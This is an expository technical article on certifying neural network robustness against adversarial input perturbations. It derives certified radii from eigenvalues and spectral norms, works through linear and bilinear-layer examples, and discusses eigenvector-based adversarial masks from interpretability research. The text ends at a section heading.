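# Spectral bounds on worst-case input perturbations for certifying neural network robustness

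## What a certificate states and the linear algebra behind it

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of several classes. Neural networks do this accurately, but a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the input can make a trained network switch to a wrong class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery to two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues evaded support vector machines and neural networks at test time, and Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Many defences followed, but stronger attacks broke a good number of them, since a test covers only the perturbations someone tried.

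A robustness certificate is a proof that no input perturbation smaller than a stated size can change the network's answer. Spectral methods build such proofs from the eigenvalues and singular values of matrices, usually the network's weight matrices or matrices derived from them.

### The task

Let $F$ be a network that takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns one score for each class. The network predicts the class $c$ with the highest score. A perturbation $\delta$ is another list of $d$ numbers, and we measure its size by its Euclidean length $\|\delta\|$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Given $F$, $x$ and a radius $r$, the task is to prove that $F$ still predicts $c$ at $x+\delta$ for every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le r$.

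It helps to look at one rival class at a time. For a rival $j$, the margin function is

$$f_j(x) = F_c(x) - F_j(x),$$

the score of the predicted class minus the score of the rival. The prediction holds against $j$ while $f_j$ is positive, and the decision boundary between the two classes is the set of inputs where $f_j$ is zero. The smallest of the values $f_j(x)$ over all rivals is the margin at $x$. It measures a gap between scores and not a distance between inputs, so a large margin on its own proves nothing about robustness.

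Ideally, one would know the true distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, which is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the class. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, write this distance as a minimization problem and note that it is typically non-convex and intractable. For networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, exact verification is NP-complete. So in practice people bound the true distance from above and below.

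An attack approaches it from above. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, replace the network near the current point by its linear approximation, step to the boundary of that approximation, and repeat until the class changes. The perturbation that comes out does change the answer, so the true distance cannot be larger than its length. But the search is greedy and may miss a shorter one. A certified radius approaches from below: it is a distance within which someone has proved that the class stays the same. In one line,

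$$\text{certified radius} \;\le\; \text{true distance} \;\le\; \text{smallest successful attack found}.$$

All three numbers belong to a single input, so *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) calls the two outer ones instance-specific. Those two can be far apart. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) reports a median attack length of 0.97 and a median certified radius of 0.012 for a small image classifier with ordinary training. The shortest successful perturbations might be nearly as long as the ones the attack found, or the attack might have missed much shorter ones. A small certified radius is therefore not evidence that a network is fragile, nor is a failed attack evidence that it is robust.

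A certificate also proves only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a certificate at that image proves that it makes the same mistake on every nearby image. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require the true label, which is unknown at the time of prediction. Certified accuracy, the usual summary figure, is therefore measured on a labelled test set. It is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least a stated size.

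### Eigenvalues and the Rayleigh quotient

A quadratic form is a function $x^T Q x = \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}x_i x_j$, where $Q$ is a square matrix. We can always take $Q$ to be symmetric, because replacing $Q$ by $(Q+Q^T)/2$ doesn't change the form's values. Symmetry is useful because a symmetric $n \times n$ matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_n$ and mutually perpendicular unit eigenvectors $q_1,\dots,q_n$, with $Qq_i = \lambda_i q_i$.

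The Rayleigh quotient is the quadratic form divided by the squared length of the input, $x^TQx / x^Tx$. Scaling $x$ does not change it, so it depends only on the direction of $x$. Its minimum and maximum are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $Q$.

The proof takes a few lines. Write $x$ in the eigenvector basis as $x = \sum_i a_i q_i$. Because the $q_i$ are perpendicular and have length 1, $x^Tx = \sum_i a_i^2$ and $x^TQx = \sum_i \lambda_i a_i^2$. Hence

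$$\frac{x^TQx}{x^Tx} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i a_i^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, so it lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues. Setting $x = q_1$ puts all the weight on $\lambda_1$, and $x = q_n$ puts it all on $\lambda_n$, so both bounds are attained.

In their Stanford lecture slides *Symmetric matrices and quadratic forms*, Boyd and Lall use a $2\times 2$ matrix with $-1/2$ on the diagonal and $3/2$ off it. Its eigenvalues are 1, in the direction $(1,1)$, and $-2$, in the direction $(1,-1)$. The input $(1,0)$ lies halfway between those directions, and its Rayleigh quotient is $-1/2$, the average of the two eigenvalues. Over all inputs of length 1, the quadratic form stays between $-2$ and 1.

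### Singular values and the spectral norm

Most weight matrices are not symmetric, and many are not square. For a matrix $W$, we want to know how much it can stretch a vector. $W$ maps the unit ball to an ellipsoid, and Boyd and Lall, in *Singular Value Decomposition*, introduce the singular values of $W$ as the lengths of that ellipsoid's semiaxes. The largest singular value is the spectral norm $\|W\|$, which is the largest possible ratio $\|Wx\|/\|x\|$.

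The Rayleigh quotient gives a way to compute it. Squaring the ratio,

$$\frac{\|Wx\|^2}{\|x\|^2} = \frac{x^T (W^TW)\, x}{x^Tx},$$

which is the Rayleigh quotient of the symmetric matrix $W^TW$. Its maximum is the largest eigenvalue of $W^TW$, so

$$\|W\| = \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(W^TW)}.$$

Boyd and Lall, in *Matrix norm*, consider the matrix $W$ with rows $(1,2)$, $(3,4)$ and $(5,6)$, for which $W^TW$ has eigenvalues 90.7 and 0.265. Taking square roots shows that $W$ stretches one direction by a factor of 9.53 and shrinks the perpendicular direction to 0.514 of its length. A bound that uses only the spectral norm, 9.53, is therefore very pessimistic for perturbations in the second direction.

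Singular values also discard sign. The symmetric $2 \times 2$ matrix above has eigenvalues 1 and $-2$, so its spectral norm is 2, the larger of their absolute values. The norm alone bounds the quadratic form between $-2$ and 2 on unit vectors, while the eigenvalues give the narrower range from $-2$ to 1. The sign matters for a margin function because only a decrease in the margin threatens the prediction.

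### The linear classifier, in full

Linear classifiers are the one case where everything above collapses into a single exact formula. Let the score of class $j$ be $w_j \cdot x + b_j$, with a weight vector $w_j$ and a constant $b_j$. Then

$$f_j(x+\delta) = f_j(x) + (w_c - w_j)\cdot\delta.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the last term is at least $-\|w_c-w_j\|\,\|\delta\|$, and it equals that value when $\delta$ points exactly against $w_c - w_j$. So $f_j$ stays positive as long as $\|\delta\| < f_j(x)/\|w_c-w_j\|$, and a perturbation of exactly that length brings it to zero. Taking the nearest rival,

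$$r(x) = \min_{j\ne c} \frac{f_j(x)}{\|w_c-w_j\|}.$$

Hein and Andriushchenko state that their general bound is attained in this case. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive the same formula geometrically. The inputs classified as $c$ form a polyhedron, and each face is the boundary with one rival class. The shortest successful perturbation is the perpendicular from $x$ to the closest face.

An example shows why the minimum must run over all rivals. Suppose a classifier has three classes with weight vectors $w_A = (1,2)$, $w_B = (-2,-2)$ and $w_C = (1,1)$, and no constants. For the input $x = (0,1)$, the scores are 2, $-2$ and 1, so the classifier predicts $A$.

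| Rival | Margin function at $x$ | Weight difference | Its length | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B$ | 4 | $(3,4)$ | 5 | 0.8 |
| $C$ | 1 | $(0,1)$ | 1 | 1.0 |

Class $C$ has the second-highest score, but the decision boundary with $B$, the lowest-scoring class, is closer to the input. The perturbation $(-0.48, -0.64)$ has length 0.8 and moves the input to $(-0.48, 0.36)$, where $A$ and $B$ tie at 0.24. The exact radius is therefore 0.8, and in this example the certified radius and the length of the best attack are also 0.8.

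### From margin to radius for any network

Beyond the linear case the slope of the margin function changes from place to place, and one needs a bound on how steep it can get. The Lipschitz constant of $F$ is the largest ratio of output change to input change. If $L$ is that constant, or any upper bound on it, then

$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\| \le L\,\|\delta\|$$

for every $x$ and $\delta$. A global constant covers all inputs, a local one only a stated region. For a single linear layer the global constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix.

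Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the rule on which most spectral certificates rest:

$$\frac{\text{margin at } x}{\sqrt2\, L}\ \text{ is a certified radius.}$$

The $\sqrt 2$ comes from the fact that a margin compares two scores. Let $a$ be the change in the predicted class's score and $b$ the change in the rival's. The margin function falls by $b - a$, which is at most $|a|+|b|$. The Lipschitz bound limits the two changes jointly, to $a^2+b^2 \le L^2\|\delta\|^2$. Under that limit the sum $|a|+|b|$ is largest when the changes are equal in size, each $L\|\delta\|/\sqrt2$, and the sum is then $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$. So the margin function stays positive whenever $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$ is smaller than its value at $x$. (At exact equality there may be a tie, so the safe statement uses strict inequality.)

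*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) explains the same step geometrically. In the space of scores, the nearest point where two classes tie is at a distance of margin$/\sqrt2$, and dividing by $L$ converts this to a distance in the input space. The factor $\sqrt2$ depends on the norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) derives a factor of $2^{1-1/p}$ for the $p$-norm when the same norm measures inputs and outputs, which gives $\sqrt2$ for the Euclidean norm and 2 for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any one entry.

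The rule is sound, meaning that it never certifies an input as robust when it is not, but it is rarely tight. In the three-class example, the spectral norm of the weight matrix is 3.83 and the margin is 1, so the rule certifies a radius of $1/(\sqrt2 \times 3.83) \approx 0.18$, while the true distance is 0.8. The radius is too small because the rule divides the smallest margin, which belongs to $C$, by a slope that only the margin function for $B$ comes close to. Bounding each margin function separately avoids this. If $L_j$ is a Lipschitz constant for $f_j$, then the smallest of the ratios $f_j(x)/L_j$ is also a certified radius, and for a linear classifier it is exact. When a network ends in a linear layer with weight vectors $w_j$, Tsuzuku and colleagues take $L_j$ to be $\|w_c-w_j\|$ times a Lipschitz constant for everything before that layer. They used this sharper version in their experiments.

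One can also restrict the region. For a network with continuous derivatives, Hein and Andriushchenko bound the gradient of $f_j$ only inside a ball of radius $R$ around the input, which gives the certified radius

$$\min\left\{R,\ \min_{j\ne c}\frac{f_j(x)}{\max_{\|y-x\|\le R}\|\nabla f_j(y)\|}\right\}.$$

The argument integrates the slope along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$. That line stays inside the ball only if $\|\delta\|\le R$, so the certified radius is capped at $R$. A larger $R$ raises this cap but may also increase the maximum slope over the ball, so one searches for the $R$ that gives the largest certified radius. The argument for local bounds is that a good robust classifier should be nearly flat over large regions and steep only between classes, while a global constant reflects only the steep part.

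The network with the median attack of 0.97 and the median certified radius of 0.012 gives some idea of how much each of these simplifications loosens the certificate. Tsuzuku and colleagues split the gap into factors. Their computed bound on $L$ exceeded their estimate of the true global constant by a factor of 39.9. Going from the global to the local constant accounted for a factor of 1.13, and the remaining distance to the attack for 1.82. They estimated the true constants from the steepest gradients they could find, and such estimates can only be too low, so 39.9 is probably somewhat too high and 1.82 too low. Even so, most of the gap seems to come from the bound on $L$ and rather little from the margin rule.

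Replacing the bound with the estimate would invalidate the proof, because the radius may be too large if the true constant is larger than the number in the denominator. Luo and colleagues make this point about CLEVER, whose figures are tighter but are not certificates, because the method estimates local constants from sampled gradients.

What one has to bound, then, depends on how the network is built.

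| Kind of network | Form of the margin function | Quantity to bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weighted sum of the input's entries | Length of the weight difference |
| One quadratic layer (a bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear maps of the input entry by entry) | Quadratic form $x^TQx$ | Extreme eigenvalues of the interaction matrix $Q$ |
| Smooth activations | Curved function with a continuously changing slope | Eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, across the region |
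| Stacked ordinary layers | Linear maps alternating with simple activations such as ReLU | Lipschitz constant of the whole stack, from the spectral norms of its layers |
| Stacked quadratic layers | Polynomial whose degree can double with each layer | Lowest value of that polynomial inside the ball |
| Gates and attention (layers that multiply one function of the input by another) | Products of factors that all vary with the input | Local Lipschitz constant over a stated region |

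## One quadratic layer: getting a radius from eigenvalues

A bilinear layer applies two weight matrices $W$ and $V$ to its input and multiplies the results entry by entry. Hidden unit $a$ has the value $(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)$, where $w_a$ and $v_a$ are the $a$-th rows of $W$ and $V$. An output matrix $P$ then mixes the hidden units, with no activation function. A classifier with one such layer has a quadratic margin function, and the eigenvalues of one matrix per rival class are enough to compute a certified radius in closed form.

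Most of the interest in these layers comes from interpretability, the effort to explain what a trained network computes. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, showed that a bilinear layer, though nonlinear in its input, can be described using only linear operations and a third-order tensor (a three-dimensional array of numbers). A ReLU layer has no such description, and because a small change of input can switch a ReLU on, one has to run the layer to learn what it does. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Decomposition*, argue that this is why it is difficult to give guarantees about networks.

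Bilinear layers seem to perform almost as well as gated ones. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer language models on short stories, using either bilinear layers or SwiGLU, a gated layer. With the same amount of data, the bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model 1.321. With the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Deployed language models still use gated layers, but getting a bilinear layer probably doesn't require training a model from scratch, although *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) concludes that it does. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, an already trained model with 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually made its activation function linear during further training on 400 million tokens. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy they trained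 equally long without the change.

### From the weights to a symmetric matrix

To set up the certificate for a predicted class $c$ and a rival $j$:

1. Take the difference of the two class directions. A linear head assigns each class a vector $h_j$, and the class's score is the dot product of $h_j$ with the layer's output. The vector $u = P^T(h_c-h_j)$ then has one entry per hidden unit.
2. Write the margin function as a quadratic form:
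$$f(x)=\sum_a u_a\,(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)=x^TBx,\qquad B=\sum_a u_a\,w_av_a^T.$$
3. Keep the symmetric part, $Q=(B+B^T)/2$. This is the interaction matrix: its entries are the weights that the margin function gives to products of two input entries.
4. If a linear embedding $E$ comes before the bilinear layer, replace $Q$ by $E^TQE$. The matrix then acts on the pixels, which are what an attacker can change.

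A small example shows what can go wrong. Let $W$ have rows $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$, and let $V$ have rows $(1,-1)$ and $(1,0)$. The hidden units are $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)=x_1^2-x_2^2$ and $2x_1^2$. Suppose that the score of class $A$ is the second hidden unit and the score of class $B$ is minus the first. The margin function of $A$ over $B$ is their sum, $3x_1^2-x_2^2$, and step 2 gives

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

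The off-diagonal entries of $B$ contribute $-x_1x_2$ and $+x_1x_2$, so they cancel in the quadratic form, but they still affect the eigenvalues. $B$ has eigenvalues 2.73 and $-0.73$, while the quadratic form at $(0,1)$ is $-1$, which is below both. The Rayleigh quotient bound holds only for symmetric matrices, so a program that skips step 3 can issue false certificates.

It's better to subtract the two classes' matrices before computing eigenvalues than to compute each class's eigenvalues separately and combine them. Combining them gives a valid bound, because the smallest eigenvalue of $Q_c-Q_j$ is at least the smallest eigenvalue of $Q_c$ minus the largest of $Q_j$, but that bound can be very loose. If both classes had the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(3,-1)$, their difference would be zero everywhere, yet the combined bound would be $-4$. A ten-class problem has 45 pairs of classes, and swapping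 the two classes in a pair only flips the signs of the eigenvalues, so 45 decompositions are enough for all inputs.

### The change in the output, not its size

The most common mistake is to read a radius directly off the eigenvalues of $Q$. In the example, the margin at $x=(1,1)$ is 2, and the perturbation $(-0.317,\,0.183)$, which has length 0.366, reduces it to zero. The smallest eigenvalue is $-1$, so any perturbation $\delta$ satisfies $\delta^TQ\delta\ge-\|\delta\|^2$. Using this bound alone would give a radius of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, which is far too large.

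The trouble is that $\delta^TQ\delta$ is the layer's output when the perturbation is the whole input. The Rayleigh quotient bounds the size of an output, and a certificate needs a bound on the change from $x$ to $x+\delta$, which is

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)=2x^TQ\delta+\delta^TQ\delta.$$

The cross term $2x^TQ\delta$ depends on the input, and for short perturbations it is usually much larger than the other term. (The size alone settles the matter only when every eigenvalue of $Q$ is positive. Then $f$ is positive at every nonzero input and the rival never wins anywhere.)

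Each term has a simple lower bound. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $2x^TQ\delta\ge-2\|Qx\|\,\|\delta\|$. By the Rayleigh quotient, $\delta^TQ\delta\ge\lambda_{\min}\|\delta\|^2$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $Q$. Let $m=\max(0,-\lambda_{\min})$, which measures how strongly the margin function can curve downwards. For every perturbation of length at most $r$,

$$f(x+\delta)\ \ge\ f(x)-2r\|Qx\|-r^2m.$$

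Replacing a positive $\lambda_{\min}$ by zero gives away a little, but the right-hand side then never increases as $r$ grows, so checking it at one radius covers all shorter perturbations as well. It reaches zero at

$$r=\frac{f(x)}{\|Qx\|+\sqrt{\|Qx\|^2+m\,f(x)}}.$$

This formula still works when $m=0$, unlike the textbook solution of the quadratic equation, which has $m$ in the denominator. With $m=0$ it becomes $f(x)/(2\|Qx\|)$, the margin divided by the length of the gradient, which is the formula for a linear classifier. The linear formula applies here because a function that curves upwards in every direction stays above its tangent plane.

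In the example, $Qx=(3,-1)$ has length 3.162, so the gradient has length 6.325. With margin 2 and $m=1$,

$$r=\frac{2}{3.162+\sqrt{10+2}}=0.302.$$

The true distance is easy to find by hand here because the decision boundary $3x_1^2=x_2^2$ is two lines through the origin. The nearer one, $x_2=\sqrt3\,x_1$, is $(\sqrt3-1)/2=0.366$ away.

The certificate falls short by about a sixth because it adds two worst cases that occur in different directions. The slope is steepest along $(-3,1)$, and the function curves downwards most along $(0,1)$. Along $(-3,1)$ the function curves upwards, so a step of 0.302 in that direction leaves a margin of 0.33, whereas the bound allows the margin to fall to zero. An exact calculation finds the single perturbation that minimizes the sum of the slope and curvature terms, which is feasible for one quadratic layer.

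The same input also shows what the various shortcuts do.

| Calculation at $x=(1,1)$ | Radius | Is it a certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of $Q$ without the cross term | 1.414 | No, larger than the true distance |
| Full formula, but with $B$ in place of $Q$ | 0.461 | No, larger than the true distance |
| Margin divided by gradient length | 0.316 | Not in general |
| Full formula | 0.302 | Yes |
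| Full formula with the spectral norm, 3, in place of $m$ | 0.279 | Yes |
| True distance | 0.366 | |

The gradient-only figure of 0.316 happens to be below the true distance, so a test on this input alone wouldn't reveal the error. The last certificate in the table is looser because the spectral norm counts the eigenvalue 3 against the predicted class, even though curvature in that direction helps that class.

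With several rivals, one computes a radius for each and keeps the smallest. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, proved that keeping the smallest does not itself make the result too cautious, provided that the prediction at $x$ is not a tie. A tie between $c$ and a rival $j$ doesn't matter at an input where a third class beats both, but this can't happen at the closest input to $x$ where any rival ties with $c$. Every input closer than that still has $c$ strictly ahead of all rivals, so by continuity no class can be ahead of $c$ at the tie itself. The prediction is therefore about to change at that point. All the slack in the final radius comes from the bounds for the individual rivals.

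Layers without biases allow a quick sanity check. All scores are zero at the zero input, so every class ties there and no valid radius can exceed the length of $x$. Doubling the input doubles both the true distance and the certified radius, so a radius is informative only relative to the scale of the data.

### Biases

Many layers add constants before multiplying, so that the hidden units are the entries of $(Wx+b)\odot(Vx+c)$, where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Expanding the product gives a quadratic part, a linear part $c\odot Wx+b\odot Vx$, and a constant $b\odot c$. To bring this back to a quadratic form, Pearce and colleagues append a 1 to the input and the bias vectors to the matrices, which gives $x'=(x,1)$, $W'=[W,b]$ and $V'=[V,c]$. (The formula printed in their paper attaches the second bias to both matrices, presumably by a slip.)

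For explaining the layer this is all one needs. For a certificate there is a catch, because nobody can perturb the appended 1. Its row and column therefore have to come out again. Split the enlarged symmetric matrix into blocks,

$$Q'=\begin{pmatrix}A&q\\q^T&s\end{pmatrix},\qquad f(x)=x^TAx+2q\cdot x+s.$$

The change in the margin is now $2(Ax+q)\cdot\delta+\delta^TA\delta$. So the formula for $r$ is the same, except that $\|Ax+q\|$ replaces $\|Qx\|$ and $m$ is computed from the smallest eigenvalue of $A$. In code, one multiplies $Q'$ by $x'$, deletes the last entry of the result, and computes the eigenvalues of only the block $A$.

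For example, the single hidden unit $(1+x_1)(1-x_1)=1-x_1^2$ has the enlarged matrix $\mathrm{diag}(-1,1)$, with $A=-1$, $q=0$ and $s=1$. At the origin the margin is 1 and the gradient is zero. Dividing the margin by the slope would give an infinite radius, although a step of length 1 along $x_1$ reaches the decision boundary. The full formula gives the exact radius, $1/(0+\sqrt{0+1})=1$. Failing to remove the appended entry gives $1/(1+\sqrt2)=0.414$. This is still a valid certificate, since it covers all the real perturbations along with some impossible ones, but it is less than half the true radius.

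### What trained bilinear classifiers look like

For a trained model, the formula depends on $\|Qx\|$ at the inputs of interest and the most negative eigenvalue of $Q$. Pearce and colleagues studied the spectra of interaction matrices in detail but did not compute certified radii. They trained small classifiers on MNIST, which contains 28×28 images of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Each model has a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear head. For each digit, they used the head's vector as the output direction and decomposed the resulting matrix without using any images.

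Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for a digit were non-negligible. For the digit 5, the two largest positive eigenvalues belong to patterns for the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two to patterns for the bottom segment. Negative eigenvalues tend to belong to features that are evidence against the digit. For the digit 4, the pattern with the most negative eigenvalue would most likely turn a 4 into a 9. $m$ concerns such directions because the score curves downwards along them.

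The small eigenvalues hardly affect accuracy. In an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The top eigenvectors were also stable across training runs of models of the same size, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

Having only a few large eigenvalues does not show that a model is robust, because the certificate does not depend on how many eigenvalues are large. A matrix with one eigenvalue of $-5$ and 511 zeros has $m=5$, while a matrix with 512 eigenvalues of $-0.1$ has $m=0.1$. The spectra also describe single digits, but a certificate needs the difference between two digits' matrices.

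One of the experiments did use a difference. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on a puzzle from an interpretability challenge, in which a classifier had to answer "true" if an image was similar to a particular picture of a 1 or to its negative. They decomposed the "true" direction minus the "false" direction and consistently found one large positive eigenvalue and little else. When the model answers "true", its margin function therefore curves almost only upwards, so $m$ is close to zero. When it answers "false", the margin function has the opposite sign, and $m$ is roughly as large as the big eigenvalue. The two answers can thus have quite different certified radii at the same margin and slope. This model also depended on biases, because it had to learn a threshold for the similarity, so its certificate would need the block $A$.

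### Noise during training

Without regularization, the leading eigenvectors of the digit models put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, which are almost never lit in the training data. Pearce and colleagues treat this as a visible sign of overfitting. Adding Gaussian noise to the images during training removed these large edge weights and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Dropout, which randomly switches off units, had little effect even at high rates. In the workshop paper, adding noise to every layer's input raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%.

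The effect of noise on the eigenvalues is less clear, because the paper contradicts itself. The main text reports that more noise lowers the rank of the spectrum. An appendix measures the effective number of eigenvalues as $(\sum_i|\lambda_i|)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, which equals $k$ when $k$ eigenvalues are equally large and the rest are zero. By that measure, noise increased the number of important eigenvalues, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced it. The appendix is more careful than the main text, so it is probably right.

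It also agrees with a short calculation. If each entry of the input receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the margin function is

$$4\sigma^2\|Qx\|^2+2\sigma^4\sum_i\lambda_i^2.$$

Training a model to classify noisy images correctly favors keeping this variance low, and so keeping $\|Qx\|$ and the squared eigenvalues small. Many moderate eigenvalues have a smaller sum of squares than a few large ones with the same total, which may be why the number of important eigenvalues went up. The calculation also suggests that noise should improve the certificate, which depends on $\|Qx\|$ and the eigenvalues, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

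Training with noise does not replace a certificate. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each of 784 pixels has a typical length of $0.15\times28=4.2$, but its component along any fixed direction is typically only 0.15, because the rest is spread over the other 783 dimensions. An adversarial perturbation can lie entirely along the most harmful direction.

### Attacks read off the weights

Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this with adversarial masks, fixed patterns added to any image to make the model classify it as a chosen digit. They computed the masks from the eigenvectors alone, with no training and without running the model.

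The obvious mask for the digit 3, one of its leading eigenvectors, may also raise the scores of other digits. Each digit has its own symmetric matrix. The eigenvectors of one matrix are perpendicular to each other, but eigenvectors of different digits can overlap. Suppose an eigenvector for 3 is $(1,0)$ and one for 8 is $(0.8,0.6)$. Adding $(1,0)$ to an image changes its overlap with the first by 1 and with the second by 0.8, so the score for 8 may rise too. Adding the mask $(1,-1.33)$ instead still changes the overlap with the first by 1, but changes the overlap with the second by only $0.8-1.33\times 0.6\approx 0$.

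The general method is to collect the chosen eigenvectors, in this case the top ten positive ones, in a matrix and compute its pseudoinverse, which extends the matrix inverse to matrices that have none. Each vector of the pseudoinverse has overlap 1 with its own eigenvector and 0 with all the others. This selectivity requires a longer mask. The mask in the example has length 1.67, while the plain eigenvector achieves the same overlap with length 1. The mask that Pearce and colleagues derived from the eigenvector for 3 also doesn't look like a 3, although the eigenvector itself does.

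They tested the masks on a model that they had trained with noise of standard deviation 0.15. As a baseline, they shuffled the pixels of each mask, which preserves its length and pixel values but destroys the pattern. On average, the masks from the top three eigenvectors reduced accuracy significantly more than the shuffled versions did, and they more often made the model output the intended digit. In a second test, they attacked a model trained without regularization, restricting the mask to pixels at the outer edge of the image that are active in fewer than 1% of the samples. This also worked better than the random baseline, which confirms that the edge artefacts in the eigenvectors influence the model's predictions.

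A shuffled mask is a weak baseline, since a random direction in 784 dimensions has little effect on most classifiers. The comparison shows that the eigenvectors matter causally, but not that the masks are close to the shortest successful perturbations. They probably aren't, because the same mask is used for every image and its construction favours selectivity over short length. Comparing the masks with an optimized attack such as DeepFool would test this better.

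In any case the masks are attacks, so they can only bound the true distance from above and prove nothing about robustness. For a quadratic margin function one can at least get the best upper bound that a given mask $p$ allows, because

$$f(x+tp)=f(x)+2t\,x^TQp+t^2\,p^TQp$$

is a quadratic equation in the scale $t$. In the $\mathrm{diag}(3,-1)$ example, the direction $(-1,1)$ reaches the boundary at $t=0.268$, a perturbation of length 0.379. Together with the certificate, this pins the true distance between 0.302 and 0.379 without anyone having to solve for it. It also provides a test of the code, since a successful mask that is shorter than the certified radius would mean that one of the two calculations is wrong.

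### From an explanation to a proved bound

Discussing safety, Pearce and colleagues suggest that one could "plausibly prove bounds on a layer's outputs" by quantifying the weights that an explanation leaves out. They do not prove such bounds, but for a single layer the eigendecomposition shows what a proof would require.

Suppose we explain a margin function by the few largest eigenvalues of its interaction matrix $Q$ and discard the rest. Then $Q=K+R$, where $K$ contains the kept eigenvalues and $R$ the dropped ones. If no dropped eigenvalue exceeds $\rho$ in absolute value, then $|x^TRx|\le\rho\|x\|^2$ for every input $x$, which is a proved bound on the explanation's error. With $\rho=0.01$ and inputs of norm 8, the error is at most 0.64.

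A certificate's bound must hold at every input within distance $r$ of $x$. The simplest bound uses the largest input length in that ball, which gives an error of at most $\rho(\|x\|+r)^2$. With $r=1$ this is 0.81, which may well exceed the margin. Bounding only the change again gives a tighter result. The dropped part's contribution at $x$ is known exactly, and moving to $x+\delta$ can lower it by at most $2r\|Rx\|+r^2\rho$. Since $\|Rx\|\le\rho\|x\|=0.08$, this is at most 0.17. The remaining step is to bound the part that the explanation keeps, which has only a few directions.

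None of this improves the radius. A computer can quickly find all the eigenvalues of a matrix with a few hundred rows, so the full formula needs no truncation. The benefit would be a proof that a short explanation accounts for the model's behaviour on every input in the ball.

The evidence that a few eigenvectors suffice comes from averages over a dataset. In the six-layer story model, Pearce and colleagues found a feature that responds to phrases such as "not good". Its interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and $-0.66$. The approximation from these two alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual value, and 0.76 over the inputs on which the feature was active. The largest dropped eigenvalue limits the error at an input chosen to lie along the dropped eigenvectors, but average measures such as these correlations, or the accuracy of a truncated digit classifier,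 do not.

In that language model, the quadratic form also acts on the output of the earlier layers, not on the text, so a bound for the bilinear layer covers only perturbations of the vector that enters it. To extend the bound to changes in the text, one would also have to bound how far those changes can move that vector through the earlier layers.

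## One quadratic layer: the exact worst case, and what changes in other norms

The closed formula gives a certified radius that is somewhat too small. To find the exact one, we need the single perturbation that lowers the margin most:

$$\text{minimize}\quad 2\,x^TQ\delta+\delta^TQ\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|\le r.$$

(With biases, $Ax+q$ replaces $Qx$ and $A$ replaces $Q$.) An efficient method can guarantee the global minimum of this function even if $Q$ has a negative eigenvalue, which makes the function non-convex. For most non-convex functions, no efficient method can do this. The problem is called the trust-region problem because many general-purpose optimization methods repeatedly minimize a quadratic model of a function inside a ball where the model is assumed to be accurate.

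### Recognizing the worst perturbation

A perturbation $\delta$ in the ball is a global minimizer exactly when some number $\mu$ satisfies four conditions:

1. $(Q+\mu I)\,\delta=-Qx$.
2. $\mu\ge 0$.
3. $Q+\mu I$ has no negative eigenvalues.
4. $\mu=0$ unless $\delta$ lies on the sphere $\|\delta\|=r$.

Wang and Xia (2014), in *Strong Duality for Generalized Trust Region Subproblem*, credit these conditions to Gay (1981) and to Moré and Sorensen (1983). Conditions 1, 2 and 4 are the usual ones for a constrained minimum. A minimum that is only local can satisfy those three, but it cannot also satisfy condition 3.

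Adding the term $\mu(\|\delta\|^2-r^2)$ to the function shows why the conditions are sufficient. Condition 3 makes the sum convex, and condition 1 makes its slope zero at $\delta$, so $\delta$ minimizes the sum over all perturbations of any length. Inside the ball the added term is never positive, so the sum never exceeds the original function. Condition 4 makes the term zero at $\delta$, so the two are equal there. Therefore no other perturbation in the ball gives the original function a lower value than $\delta$ does.

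### One equation in one unknown

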